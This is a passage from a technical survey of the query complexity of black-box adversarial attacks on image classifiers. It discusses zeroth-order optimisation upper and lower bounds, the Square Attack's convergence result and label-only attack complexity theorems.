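Two-point methods lose their advantage if every reply has independent noise, because subtracting two nearby replies no longer cancels it. The attacker has to query points that are far apart instead. Suppose the loss is linear over a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 and the noise has size 1. With T queries at random points on the ball's surface, the attacker can estimate each of the gradient's d components with a variance of about d/T. The squared errors add up to about d²/T, so the estimated gradient is off by about d/√T. Getting within τ of the lowest loss therefore takes on the order of d²/τ² queries.

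No method can beat this quadratic figure, even for linear losses, and nobody has shown that it is achievable for all convex ones. *A simple and improved algorithm for noisy, convex, zeroth-order optimisation* (Carpentier, 2024) proves an error bound of d²/√T up to logarithmic factors, which corresponds to d⁴/τ² evaluations. The proof assumes that the minimum isn't too close to the edge of the allowed region. This assumption suits l-infinity attacks poorly, since Andriushchenko and colleagues observe that successful perturbations are usually at the corners of the allowed ball.

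### Sign steps and the allowed ball

In *signSGD via Zeroth-Order Oracle*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019) analyse a zeroth-order version of PGD's sign step. They prove that after T steps on an image of dimension d, the gradient length is on the order of √(d/T), plus errors that shrink as the method averages more measurements per step. When those errors are small, reaching a gradient length of τ takes on the order of d/τ² steps. The number of queries is larger because each step uses several measurements.

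The factor d in this step count would appear even if every sign were correct. A sign step of size η has l2 length η√d, so curvature can offset up to βη²d/2 of the first-order decrease. That decrease is η times the sum of the absolute slopes, which can be as small as η‖g‖ if only one pixel value has a nonzero slope. In that case, the guaranteed decrease with the best η is ‖g‖²/(2βd). If all the slopes are equally large, the first-order decrease is √d times larger and the factor d disappears.

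The guarantees so far for smooth non-convex losses assume that the image can move anywhere. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), gives a method that keeps the image inside the allowed ball without projection. At each step, the method finds the allowed image that would have the lowest loss if the loss were linear, and moves part of the way towards it. For an l-infinity ball, that image is a corner. The method measures progress by the Frank–Wolfe gap, the largest fall in the loss that the current gradient predicts for any allowed image. A gap of zero means that no allowed move lowers the loss to first order.

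Frank–Wolfe takes on the order of 1/τ² steps with exact gradients. Estimating each gradient to within about τ takes on the order of d/τ² random directions, by the error formula in the previous section, so the total is on the order of d/τ⁴ queries. But the constants contain the l2 diameter of the ball, which is 2ε√d for an l-infinity ball of radius ε, so the dependence on d can be worse than linear.

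The table lists these upper bounds without constants or logarithmic factors. "Shared noise" means both evaluations in a pair use the same random draw.

| Source | Assumptions | What τ measures | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesterov and Spokoiny | Smooth, exact values | Gradient length | d/τ² |
| Nesterov | Smooth and convex, exact values | Gap to lowest loss | d/τ, or d/√τ accelerated |
| Ghadimi and Lan | Smooth, shared noise | Gradient length | d/τ⁴ |
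| Duchi and colleagues; Shamir | Convex and Lipschitz, two evaluations, shared noise | Gap to lowest loss | d/τ² |
| Protasov | Convex and Lipschitz, exact values | Gap to lowest loss | d² |
| Carpentier | Convex, one evaluation with fresh noise | Gap to lowest loss | d⁴/τ² |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Smooth, sign steps | Gradient length | d/τ² steps, with many queries per step |
| Chen, Zhou and colleagues | Smooth, image stays in the ball | Frank–Wolfe gap | d/τ⁴ |

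### The Square Attack's convergence result

The Square Attack uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. At each step, it changes a randomly placed square of the image, queries the model once, and keeps the change if the margin loss falls. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove a convergence result for this kind of random search in Proposition 2 of their paper.

Let δ be the random update. Because the search rejects any update that raises the loss, smoothness gives

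$$L(x_{t+1}) \;\le\; L(x_t) + \min\!\big\{0,\; g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2\big\}$$

The updates average to zero, so they point downhill as much as uphill. From this it follows that the expected fall in the loss is at least

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|g\cdot\delta| - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

The first term rewards updates that line up with the gradient in either direction, and the second penalizes long ones. The proposition needs one constant for each. With a step size γₜ, it assumes that $\mathbb{E}\lVert\delta\rVert^2 \le \gamma_t^2 C$ and that $\mathbb{E}|\delta\cdot v| \ge \gamma_t \tilde C\lVert v\rVert$ for every vector v. Setting γₜ = γ/√T and adding up the falls over T steps gives

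$$\min_t\, \mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla L(x_t)\rVert \;\le\; \frac{2}{\gamma\tilde C\sqrt{T}}\Big(\Delta + \frac{\gamma^2 C\beta}{2}\Big)$$

The best choice of γ is √(2Δ/(Cβ)). Solving for the number of steps that brings the bound down to τ gives

$$T = \frac{8\beta\Delta}{\tau^2}\cdot\frac{C}{\tilde C^2}$$

Andriushchenko and colleagues calculate the constants for squares of side s with c colour channels, where every value in the square changes by 2ε with its own random sign. They are $C = 4c\varepsilon^2 s^2$ and $\tilde C = \sqrt2\,c\,\varepsilon s^2/d$. The radius cancels in the ratio:

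$$\frac{C}{\tilde C^2} = \frac{2d^2}{c\,s^2}$$

If the square covers the whole image, cs² equals d and the ratio is 2d, so the step count has the usual factor of d. For a single pixel, the ratio is 2d²/c, which is quadratic in d. On a 224-by-224 image, the attack's default schedule starts with squares of side 50, where the bound is 20 times as large as for image-wide updates. For the last squares, with sides of about 3, it is more than 5,000 times as large.

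The quadratic growth comes partly from the proof, because the constant C̃ must hold for every possible gradient, including one concentrated in a small patch that a random square rarely hits. If the gradient is spread evenly, each square captures a share proportional to its area, and the ratio is 2d for any side length.

The proof also counts the curvature penalty for every update, although the search rejects bad updates and uses only a query on each. Suppose the search changes one pixel value at a time and the gradient always has only one nonzero entry. A trial picks that entry and the right sign with probability 1/(2d). If the change has size τ/β, a correct pick lowers the loss by at least τ²/(2β). The expected number of steps is then at most about 4dβΔ/τ², which is linear in d.

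The proposition also describes a somewhat different procedure from the attack. It ignores the projection that keeps the image within the allowed ball. Its steps shrink as 1/√T, while the attack always changes values by the full 2ε before clipping, even late in the search. And the attack gives all the values in a square the same sign within each colour channel, which violates the assumption about C̃. If the gradient alternates in sign like a checkerboard, its entries sum to zero over any square with an even side, and the update is always perpendicular to it. (The paper's formula for this counterexample, $(-1)^{kl}$, contains a slip, because it doesn't sum to zero over a 2-by-2 square. The checkerboard $(-1)^{k+l}$ does.)

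In practice, the procedure without the guarantee, which uses one sign per channel, works better. On a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 73 queries on average with it and 153 with independent signs. The proposition's bound is far higher, at about 4.8 billion queries for squares of side 50 if β and Δ are both 1 and τ is 0.1.

### What the guarantees promise an attacker

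With constants dropped, d/τ² at τ = 0.1 is about 307,000 evaluations for CIFAR-10 and about 27 million for Inception v3. These numbers indicate only the scale, because the dropped factor contains βΔ and β is hard to determine for a real network. The Inception v3 figure is about 2,700 times the usual ImageNet budget of 10,000 queries. At Clarifai's 2018 price, that many queries would cost about $64,000 per image.

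A small gradient does not ensure the negative margin an attacker wants. If the loss uses probabilities and the classifier is very confident, the gradient norm at the original image may already be below 0.1. The guarantee is then satisfied before the first query, while the image is still correctly classified.

An l-infinity attacker can also lower the loss substantially when the gradient has length 0.1. If the gradient's 268,203 entries follow a bell curve, their absolute values add up to about 41. In the linear approximation, a sign step of 0.05 then lowers the loss by about 2, enough to take a margin between probabilities from its highest value, 1, to its lowest, −1.

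A near-minimum is more useful. If the lowest loss in the ball is −0.3, any image in the ball with a loss within 0.2 of that minimum fools the classifier. But the attacker may succeed long before getting that close, and the theorems don't account for this.

For an l2 attack of radius ε on a convex loss with Lipschitz constant G, the leading term in Duchi and colleagues' bound on the remaining gap to the minimum loss after T steps is 2εG√(d/T). The loss at the original image is at most εG above the minimum, so the theorem guarantees no improvement until T exceeds 4d, which is about 1.07 million steps on Inception v3. For an image that needs a perturbation of only ε/20, the guarantee requires about 1.2 million steps, compared with about 670 directions in the linear model.

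The bound for smooth non-convex losses is similarly uninformative at small query budgets. One exact gradient step lowers the loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2β), and the loss can't fall by more than Δ, so the starting gradient already satisfies ‖g‖² ≤ 2βΔ. The zeroth-order bound on the average squared gradient is 2β(d+2)Δ/T, which is no better than this until T exceeds d + 2. Averaging several directions per step reduces the number of steps, but improving on the starting bound still takes about d queries. Unless a smaller effective dimension can replace d, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the first 268,000 or so queries on Inception v3, far more than an attack with a budget of 10,000 can make.

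## Can a cleverer method avoid the dimension factor?

The guarantees so far are upper bounds for particular methods, so they don't rule out a better method that needs far fewer queries. For convex losses, Zhang and colleagues mostly ruled this out in July 2026. They proved that any method that uses only loss values needs, in the worst case, about d times as many queries as a method that uses gradients, even if every value is exact.

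### What a lower bound has to specify

An oracle lower bound applies to a class of functions, such as all convex functions with Lipschitz constant 1 on a ball. It also assumes an oracle, which specifies what each query returns, such as one exact value or one noisy value. The method can be designed for that class and can use unlimited computation, so the bound counts only queries. The proof must show that any method that makes too few queries fails on some function in the class.

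The k/d limit for the linear model was already one such bound. But d + 1 exact values determine a linear loss completely, so a bound well above d requires functions that take more values to determine.

Against a deterministic method, the proof can use an adversary who doesn't fix the function in advance. The adversary answers each query as unhelpfully as possible while keeping at least one function in the class consistent with all the answers. This doesn't work against a randomized method, because the adversary can't foresee its queries. Proofs for randomized methods usually draw the function at random from a fixed distribution instead. If every deterministic method fails on most draws, so does every randomized one, because a randomized method is a random choice among deterministic ones.

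### Noisy values

The first lower bounds to show a gap between using function values and using gradients assumed that the values were noisy. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, proved that this gap is unavoidable under noise. They also found that a method that learns only which of two points has the lower value converges at the same rate as one that sees the values themselves. Similarly, the Square Attack only checks whether a change lowered the loss.

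Shamir showed in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2012) that the number of noisy values grows as d², even for smooth, strongly convex functions. (A strongly convex function curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola.) Duchi and colleagues extended the technique to Lipschitz convex functions. Their proof turns optimization into guessing a hidden list v of d signs, each +1 or −1. The loss is

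$$f_v(x) = \frac{G}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} |x_i - a v_i|$$

This function is convex with Lipschitz constant G, and its minimum lies at x = av. Each coordinate in which the method's answer has the wrong sign adds at least b = aG/√d to the loss. If we choose a so that b = 4τ/d, a method must get at least three quarters of the signs right to come within τ of the minimum loss. A random guess gets half the signs wrong, so its loss is at least 2τ above the minimum.

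Flipping one sign changes the loss by at most 2b = 8τ/d, wherever the method queries. If each reply has independent Gaussian noise of size σ, telling apart two values that differ by 8τ/d takes on the order of (σd/8τ)² replies. Each reply can help with all d signs at once, so there is no further factor of d, and the total is on the order of

$$T \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d^2}{64\,\tau^2}$$

(Proposition 3 of the paper gives 16 instead of 64, but the proof supports only 64.) For Inception v3, with a radius and Lipschitz constant of 1, noise of 0.01 and τ = 0.1, this comes to about 11 million queries.

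Fewer evaluations are needed if two of them can share the same random draw. To prove a lower bound for this case, Duchi and colleagues use a linear loss X·x whose slope vector X changes with every draw but points, on average, along the hidden sign vector. A pair of evaluations gives two inner products with the same X. Wherever the method places the two points, the pair can give only a fixed amount of information about all d signs together. The error after T pairs is therefore at least of order √(d/T), so the method needs on the order of d/τ² pairs to reach error τ, which matches the upper bound. Using more evaluations per draw reduces the number of draws but not the total number of evaluations.

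Duchi and colleagues point out that linear losses of this kind don't get much harder with only one evaluation per draw, because the noise comes entirely from the slopes. If the mean squared length of X is at most G², the noise variances along d perpendicular directions add up to at most G². If every reply instead has noise of fixed size σ, the variances add up to dσ². This extra factor of d is why the query count for linear losses was quadratic in the previous section.

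### Exact values

A classifier normally returns the same scores every time it sees the same image, so exact values model an attack more closely than noisy ones. But the arguments above give no useful lower bound for exact values. With σ = 0, the bound σ²d²/(64τ²) is zero, and if the slope vector X never changes, d + 1 queries reveal it. An exact real number also has unlimited digits, so the proof can't assume that a reply carries only a few bits.

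Before 2026, the best lower bound for randomized methods with exact values came from a more general setting. *Lower Bounds on the Oracle Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* (Braun, Guzmán and Pokutta, 2014) considers any local oracle, meaning one whose reply depends only on the function near the query point. The reply may include the value, the gradient and anything else about the local shape. The proof lets a hidden binary string determine the function and bounds how much each reply reveals about the string. For Lipschitz convex functions on an l2 ball, it shows that a method needs at least on the order of min(d, 1/τ²) queries.

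This bound also covers methods that use gradients, and gradient methods come close to it, so it can't show how many more queries a method needs when it can use only values. At τ = 1/√d, for example, the proven minimum was of order d, while the best value-only methods took about d² queries.

Zhang and colleagues closed this gap up to logarithmic factors. They consider convex functions with Lipschitz constant 2 on a ball of radius 1, and allow a method to choose its queries adaptively and at random. To come within τ of the minimum with probability at least one half, any such method needs

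$$T \;\ge\; c\,\frac{d\,\min(d,\,1/\tau^2)}{\log \min(d,\,1/\tau^2)}$$

queries, for some constant c, once d is large enough and τ small enough. When τ is above 1/√d, this is d/τ² up to a logarithm. At finer accuracies it stays at d²/log d, however small τ becomes.

### Why the maximum of random linear functions is hard

The hard functions in this proof have the form

$$f(x) = \max_{1 \le i \le m} a_i \cdot x$$

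where the vectors $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are random, with Gaussian entries and lengths of about 1. The number of vectors, m, is a small constant times min(d, 1/τ²). Together they contain md unknown numbers. A gradient query returns one whole vector, the $a_i$ that attains the maximum at the query point, so about m well-chosen gradient queries could reveal everything. A value query returns one number, which suggests that about md queries are necessary. This count isn't a proof, since one exact value can depend on many unknowns at once, but it gives the right answer up to a logarithm.

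The proof concentrates on the sum of the vectors, $s = a_1 + \dots + a_m$. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so s has length about √m, and the lowest value of f in the ball is about −1/√m, near the point of length 1 in the direction −s. A maximum is never below the average, which gives

$$f(x) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{m}\, s\cdot x$$

To reach half the possible depth, x must therefore have a cosine of about one half or more with −s, so minimizing f well requires finding the direction of s.

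Suppose that each reply also names the vector that attains the maximum. This can only help the method, and it makes the analysis manageable. The method then learns one vector's exact inner product with the query point, and that no other vector has a larger one. In any fixed direction, a random unit vector has a squared component of about 1/d. The largest of m such components has a square of up to about (log m)/d. Zhang and colleagues prove that the change in the best estimate of s after one reply has an expected squared length of at most this order, even counting everything the method learns about the other vectors.

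Successive changes to the estimate are uncorrelated, so their expected squared lengths add. After T queries, the estimate has an expected squared length of at most about T(log m)/d, while s has a squared length of about m. Until T is on the order of md/log m, the estimate captures too little of s for the method to choose an answer that aligns with s, and the rest of s is almost perpendicular to any answer it could choose. With m = 1, this is the k/d rule of the linear model.

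Kerger (2026), in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, independently proved a bound of order d²/log d for deterministic methods at an accuracy of about 1/√d. Each hard function is again a maximum of linear functions, in this case d/2 of them, but an adversary chooses their slopes during the run. For each linear function, the adversary keeps a set of the slope vectors that are still possible. Each reply removes at most one dimension from one of these sets and at most 1/(2d) of the volume of each of the others. The sets have about d²/4 dimensions in total, so half of the sets are still large after a small multiple of d²/log d queries. At that point, two functions fit every reply but have minimizers more than 1/600 apart, so a deterministic method returns the same point for both and is wrong about at least one.

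Kerger credits the solution to an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which found a first proof in 148 minutes. That proof requires accuracy of order d⁻³, and Kerger verified it in the proof checker Lean. A second run relaxed the required accuracy to 1/√d.

### What extra smoothness buys

The hard functions above have kinks, so smoothness might make the problem easier. Kerger leaves open whether, with exact values, the cost still grows faster than d for smooth or strongly convex functions. For noisy values, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Minimax Rates for Highly Smooth Strongly Convex Zeroth-Order Optimization*, answered a related question in October, in a paper produced almost entirely by an automated research system. They consider strongly convex functions with smoothness of order p, which the paper writes as β. At p = 4, for example, the third derivatives change at a bounded rate. Every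 reply has fresh Gaussian noise of size 1. For any fixed p above 2 and small enough τ, the necessary and sufficient number of queries is, up to a constant that depends on p,

$$d^2\,\tau^{-p/(p-1)}$$

Extra smoothness improves the dependence on τ but does not change the d² factor. At p = 4 the number of queries scales as d²/τ^{4/3}, and for very large p it approaches d²/τ. With τ = 0.01 and ignoring constants, the factor multiplying d² falls from 10,000 at p = 2 to about 460 at p = 4. The improvement comes from using longer probes, which is possible on a very smooth function because combining probes of several lengths cancels most of the curvature error.

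The lower bound uses a parabola with a slight tilt hidden in a small ball around the origin. The direction of the tilt depends on d random signs, and every query outside the ball returns the same value regardless of the signs. A query inside the ball can be sensitive to one sign or slightly sensitive to many, but the squares of these sensitivities add up to a small fixed total.

Earlier lower bounds left room for a better dependence on d, growing only as d^{4/3} at p = 4. Zhang, Wu and colleagues note that other researchers had already shown that the smaller exponent is correct for sums of one-variable functions. Special structure like this can reduce the dependence on d, but smoothness alone doesn't.

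The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| What a query returns | Functions | Queries needed in the worst case | Lower bound from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value and gradient | Convex, Lipschitz | min(d, 1/τ²) | Braun and colleagues |
| One exact value | Convex, Lipschitz | d · min(d, 1/τ²) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Two values with shared noise | Convex, Lipschitz | d/τ² | Duchi and colleagues |
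| One value with fresh noise | Convex, Lipschitz | At least d²/τ² | Duchi and colleagues |
| One value with fresh noise | Strongly convex, smoothness of order p | d²/τ^{p/(p−1)} | Zhang, Wu and colleagues |

### Do these bounds apply to attacks?

A lower bound concerns the worst functions in a class, and nobody has shown that the losses of trained image classifiers resemble those functions, so it doesn't show that any given network is hard to attack. The vectors in Zhang and colleagues' construction are independent and have no preferred direction, whereas Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry found that gradients on real images are partly predictable. An attacker with a substitute model knows even more about the gradient in advance.

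The lower bound still applies when losses aren't convex, as with networks, because a lower bound for convex functions also holds for any larger class that contains them. A ReLU network can compute a maximum of linear functions exactly, so some networks are as hard to optimize as the theorem requires.

How much the attacker sees also matters. In a targeted attack on a linear classifier, the loss is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score. Each score is a linear function of the image, so the loss is the maximum of a set of linear functions (999 of them for 1,000 classes), just like the hard examples. But a score-based attacker normally sees all 1,000 scores and can then work out the whole classifier with d + 1 queries. The lower bound would apply only if the classifier returned just the maximum, or if a network computed it internally and output only the result. In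 an untargeted attack on the same classifier, the margin loss is a minimum of linear functions, and the attacker only has to push one of them below zero.

The constants in these proofs are also too weak to give useful lower bounds for images. Zhang and colleagues' proof works only for d above about 22,700, which excludes CIFAR-10. For Inception v3, its bound is at most about 6,400 queries, which is less than the usual budget of 10,000. Kerger's constants give about 14 million queries at that dimension, but only for a method that has to come within 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the minimum when the radius and Lipschitz constant are 1. That tolerance is far smaller than the spacing between 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1. Both proofs were designed to show how the number of queries grows with d, and better constants may be possible.

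These theorems also assume that the attacker must find a near-minimum of the loss, which is necessary only when the allowed radius is barely large enough to fool the classifier. In Zhang and colleagues' construction, an attacker who needs only a fraction of the possible decrease in the loss needs a proportionally smaller cosine with −s, and the lower bound on queries is proportional to the square of that fraction. If a twentieth of the decrease is enough, the bound falls by a factor of about 400, the same saving as in the linear model.

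## How many queries must any attacker make to find adversarial examples?

The optimization bounds assume that an attacker must nearly minimize the loss, but any misclassification is enough. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) instead count the queries needed to cause a misclassification. They prove that, for some classifiers, this number grows with the dimension or the size of the training set, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. However, their attacker sees only labels, and the argument is much weaker when the classifier also returns scores.

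### What the attacker knows and has to produce

A learning algorithm receives a random training set and produces a two-class classifier. The attacker knows the data distribution, the true class of every input and the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. It doesn't know the training set or any random bits the algorithm used. An attacker who knew these too could rebuild the classifier without making any queries.

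The attacker submits up to q inputs, choosing each based on earlier replies, and each reply is one bit giving the predicted class. The attacker then commits to a perturbation map, a rule that moves every possible input by at most ε in the l2 norm. The attacker succeeds if the map causes at least half as many errors on fresh inputs as the best white-box attack at the same radius. For example, if a white-box attacker can cause errors on 40% of inputs, the map must cause them on at least 20%. The query complexity is the smallest q with which some attacker succeeds for at least 99% of training sets.

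In this setting, the same q queries have to serve all inputs, and the attacker can't query again once it has fixed the map, whereas the Square Attack gets a new query budget for every image. Głuch and Urbanke had in mind attackers who use their queries to train a substitute model and then work from the substitute alone. A high query complexity means that the classifier's errors are hard to map out as a whole, though a single image may still take few queries to attack.

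### The counting argument

Theorem 1 of the paper follows from counting the maps an attacker could end up with. A deterministic attacker's map depends only on the replies. Since q one-bit replies can form at most $2^q$ sequences, the attacker can end up with at most $2^q$ maps, however it chooses its queries.

Let s be the largest share of possible classifiers on which any single map succeeds, where each classifier counts in proportion to the probability of its training set. All the maps together then succeed on a share of at most $2^q s$. If the attacker may fail with probability at most κ, this share has to be at least 1 − κ, which gives

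$$q \;\ge\; \log_2 \frac{1-\kappa}{s}$$

Suppose that no single map works for more than a share $2^{-100}$ of the classifiers. An attacker then needs at least 100 queries to succeed for 99% of training sets. With 90 queries, it succeeds for at most $2^{-10}$ of them, or about one in a thousand. The same limit holds for randomized attackers. Głuch and Urbanke derive the bound using entropy, and their rule of thumb is that a decision boundary with higher entropy gives better protection.

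It is hard to show that s is tiny, and for image classifiers it may not be. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image that fools one network also fools another trained separately. If a map computed on a substitute did well enough against 30% of the possible classifiers, s would be at least 0.3 and the theorem's lower bound would be only two queries. The bound is useful only if classifiers from different training sets err on different inputs.

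### What changes when the replies are scores

Głuch and Urbanke treat only one-bit replies, but the count extends easily. If each reply carries b bits, there are at most $2^{bq}$ maps, and

$$q \;\ge\; \frac{1}{b}\,\log_2 \frac{1-\kappa}{s}$$

With s equal to $2^{-100}$ again, four queries might be enough to attack a two-class model that returns one 32-bit score. Rounding that score to four decimal places leaves about 13 bits and raises the minimum to eight. A CIFAR-10 classifier returns ten scores, or 320 bits, so the bound falls to one query. An ImageNet classifier's reply has 32,000 bits. Even if an attacker had to learn one bit for each of Inception v3's 268,203 inputs, the bound would rule out only attacks with eight queries or fewer, and it would rule out none if the scores were exact real numbers.

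An attacker may need more than four or nine queries, because the count treats every bit of a reply as useful. Neighbouring images have nearly the same scores, so the attacker learns little about most directions by comparing them. A good lower bound for score-based attacks has to measure how much useful information the attacker gets from a score, as the optimization proofs do for information about the direction of a hidden vector.

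### Nearest neighbours and straight lines

The strongest bound in the paper is for the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the class of the closest training point. The data lie on two parallel intervals in the plane, one for each class, each of length m and a distance z apart. There are 2m random training points, about one per unit length. Where two neighbouring training points of one class are far apart, the other class's region bulges into the gap between them. An attack of radius z/10 can push nearby inputs into the bulge.

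The large gaps occur in random places, and knowing where one is barely helps predict where the others are, so an attacker who makes no queries can't choose a map that targets them all. Głuch and Urbanke prove that the probability that such a map achieves at least 1 − λ times the white-box error is exponentially small in m, for some λ between 0 and 1 that depends on z. By Theorem 1, the attacker then needs on the order of m queries.

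This theorem requires the attacker to achieve at least 1 − λ times the white-box error, which can be much stricter than requiring half. At z = 10, the formulas in the proof imply that moving every input straight towards the other interval achieves nearly 60% of the white-box error when m is large. This attack needs no queries, so the query complexity would be zero under the original definition.

The bound also doesn't apply to an attacker who wants to change one particular input. That attacker can query a fine grid of points in the disc of radius z/10 around the input. The density of the training points doesn't depend on m, so the grid doesn't have to get finer as m grows. For any fraction below 1, a fixed number of queries per input is therefore enough to find that fraction of the adversarial examples, however large m is.

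A linear classifier on the same task is much easier to map. Its boundary is a line that runs roughly between the two intervals, and two binary searches, one at each end, can locate both crossings to within a thousandth of z in about 20 queries, regardless of m. Głuch and Urbanke give this argument informally. They add that a support vector machine, which puts the line as far as possible from both classes, would have no adversarial examples within this attack radius once m is large.

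### Caps on a sphere

The paper's high-dimensional example puts the two classes on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. The classifier is a quadratic neural network, whose hidden units square their inputs and whose boundary is an ellipsoid. In experiments that Głuch and Urbanke cite, such a network in 500 dimensions reached an estimated error of $10^{-20}$ after a million training examples, but an attack of radius 0.18 could still fool it on about half the inputs.

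The errors of a real ellipsoid are hard to analyse, so the proof replaces them with a spherical cap, the 1% of one sphere beyond a plane. The cap faces a random direction that the attacker doesn't know. The perturbation radius is about 2.3/√d, or 0.1 in 500 dimensions, which is just enough for a white-box attacker to move half of the sphere's points into the cap.

An attacker can find the direction by submitting random points on the sphere and averaging the ones that the classifier gets wrong. About one in a hundred of the random points lands in the cap. Each of these has a cosine of only about 2.7/√d with the cap's direction, but their components perpendicular to that direction mostly cancel in the average. By a rough calculation, reaching half the white-box error takes a cosine of about 0.7 between the average and the cap's direction. That requires d/7 points in the cap and therefore about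 14d queries, or about 7,000 in 500 dimensions. Głuch and Urbanke prove that this kind of attack succeeds with order d queries, even though it chooses all of them in advance.

The lower bound compares two caps that face nearly perpendicular directions. A fixed share of the points on the sphere can be moved into either cap but not into their overlap. A map can send each of these points into only one of the caps, so it can't do almost perfectly against both. Since random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, a single map does almost perfectly against only an exponentially small share of caps, and the attacker needs order d queries. This holds even if the attacker is allowed to fail two times out of three, but like the nearest-neighbour theorem, it covers only attackers who want almost all of the white-box error.

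The constants are again weak. "Nearly perpendicular" in this proof means within 1.8 degrees of perpendicular. In 500 dimensions, almost half of all random directions fall outside that range, so the proof gives no bound. At Inception v3's input dimension, it gives a bound of about 190 queries.

The step from one cap to the actual network is a conjecture:

| Where the classifier errs | Queries needed, with labels only | Status |
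|---|---|---|
| One cap in a random direction | Order d | Proved |
| k caps in independent random directions | Order d | Depends on an unproved conjecture |
| k caps in a given arrangement, rotated at random | Order d/k | Depends on the same conjecture |
| Outside or inside an ellipsoid, as for the real network | At least order d | Conjectured to be no easier than caps |

An ellipsoid in d dimensions has about d² parameters, so Głuch and Urbanke suggest that an attacker could map the real network's errors with about d² queries. They expect that linear classifiers and others with simple boundaries also have a query complexity at most polynomial in d.

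### Protection from accuracy and from added randomness

Theorem 4 gives a bound that grows as the classifier gets more accurate. Suppose that for at least 99% of training sets the ordinary error is at most δ, and that for at least 99% a white-box attack causes errors on a share η of inputs or more. Suppose also that at any given point within ε of the data, at most a share Cδ of the possible classifiers errs. Then

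$$q \;\ge\; \log_2 \frac{\eta}{3C\delta}$$

A fixed map sends each input to a point where the classifier errs with probability at most Cδ, so the average share of inputs on which the map causes errors is at most about Cδ. By Markov's inequality, the actual share reaches η/2 with probability at most about 2Cδ/η. The counting argument then gives the theorem.

Because of the logarithm, halving the error adds only one query to the guarantee. With C = 1 and η = 1/2, the guarantee is two queries for a classifier with 5% error and 64 for one with an error of $10^{-20}$. The condition on Cδ also fails if there are inputs that almost every trained classifier gets wrong, and the transfer of adversarial examples between models suggests that many such inputs lie near images.

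Głuch and Urbanke also describe a defense that works on top of any classifier. It uses random smoothing and a random partition of the input space, at most doubles the ordinary error, and makes the boundary unpredictable enough for Theorem 1 to apply. If the two classes are a distance w apart, an attacker with radius ε needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{w}{\varepsilon\sqrt d}$$

queries. Pixel values between 0 and 1 limit any distance between two images to √d, so this expression is never above 1/ε. Ignoring the hidden constant, a guarantee of 1,000 queries covers an l2 radius of 0.001 at best. At the usual ImageNet radius of 5, the guarantee is less than one query. Randomized defenses that people actually use aim at much larger radii and don't come with this theorem.

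### An attacker that must never miss

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) sets a harder task. Its "perfect" attacker receives n points and must find an adversarial example for every point that has one. The attacker may query the classifier about these points, and it is efficient if the number of queries grows linearly with n, which means a constant number per point.

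The number of queries needed depends on the shape of the allowed region. Take a linear classifier in the plane, where queries again return labels. If the region around a point is a square under the l1 norm, querying its four corners is enough to detect an adversarial example, because any line that cuts the square cuts off at least one corner. No finite number is enough for a disc, since a line can always cut off a thin sliver between the queried points. Ashtiani and colleagues therefore allow some tolerance. The attacker must detect every line that cuts a disc of radius 1, but may also report lines that cut only a slightly larger disc. With a tolerance of 1%, it is enough to query the 23 corners of a regular polygon that lies between the two circles.

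The same approach is infeasible in high dimensions. A query at distance 1.01 can detect only boundaries that face within about 8 degrees of the query's direction, so covering all directions in d dimensions takes at least $7^{d-1}$ queries. An attacker who may query farther away can locate the boundary with about d binary searches.

Even with tolerance, a finite number of queries isn't always enough. Ashtiani and colleagues give the example of a classifier that assigns one class to a single unknown point and the other class to everything else. No finite set of queries is sure to find that point. An attacker who only has to match half of the white-box error could ignore the point, because adversarial examples that exist for a negligible share of inputs hardly affect the average error.

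An attacker can also be used to train a robust classifier. Suppose an efficient perfect attacker exists that queries only images within the allowed regions. A learner can add the attacker's queries to its training data, and a classifier that labels all of these points correctly is robust on the original ones. The number of training examples needed for a robust classifier is of order t log²t, where t is the VC-dimension divided by τ², and τ is the accuracy of learning. (The VC-dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class of classifiers can label in every possible way.) This result also assumes that the class contains a perfectly robust classifier and that a suitable compression of the training data exists.

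The theorem implies that if robust learning needs far more data than this, no perfect attacker of this kind exists. It does not rule out an imperfect attacker that finds most of the adversarial examples with few queries, which would still be a threat in practice.

### Attacks that work on any classifier

Some results instead prove that a polynomial number of queries is enough. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any set that isn't too small. So if the set of inputs a classifier gets wrong isn't too small, almost every input has an error nearby. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) used this to show that adversarial examples exist, but it didn't show how to find them.

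Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, turned the existence result into an attack. They assume that the d values of an input are independent, and measure a perturbation by how many values it changes. The attacker sees only labels, but it can draw random inputs and check their true class. It goes through the values in order. At each one, it fills in the remaining values at random many times and queries the results to estimate the chance that a random completion is misclassified. If some choice of the current value raises this chance by at least a threshold θ, the attacker uses it. If the original value would lower the chance by θ or more, the attacker replaces it. Otherwise it leaves the value alone.

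The values it leaves alone move the chance up and down in random steps of at most about θ, which add up to about θ√d. With θ well below $e_0/\sqrt d$, where $e_0$ is the ordinary error rate, these steps rarely bring the chance down to zero. At the last value nothing remains to fill in, so the chance is either zero or one, and it usually ends at one. Each change is worth at least about θ, so the expected number of changes is about 1/θ. To raise the error rate from $e_0$ to $e_1$, the attack changes on average at most

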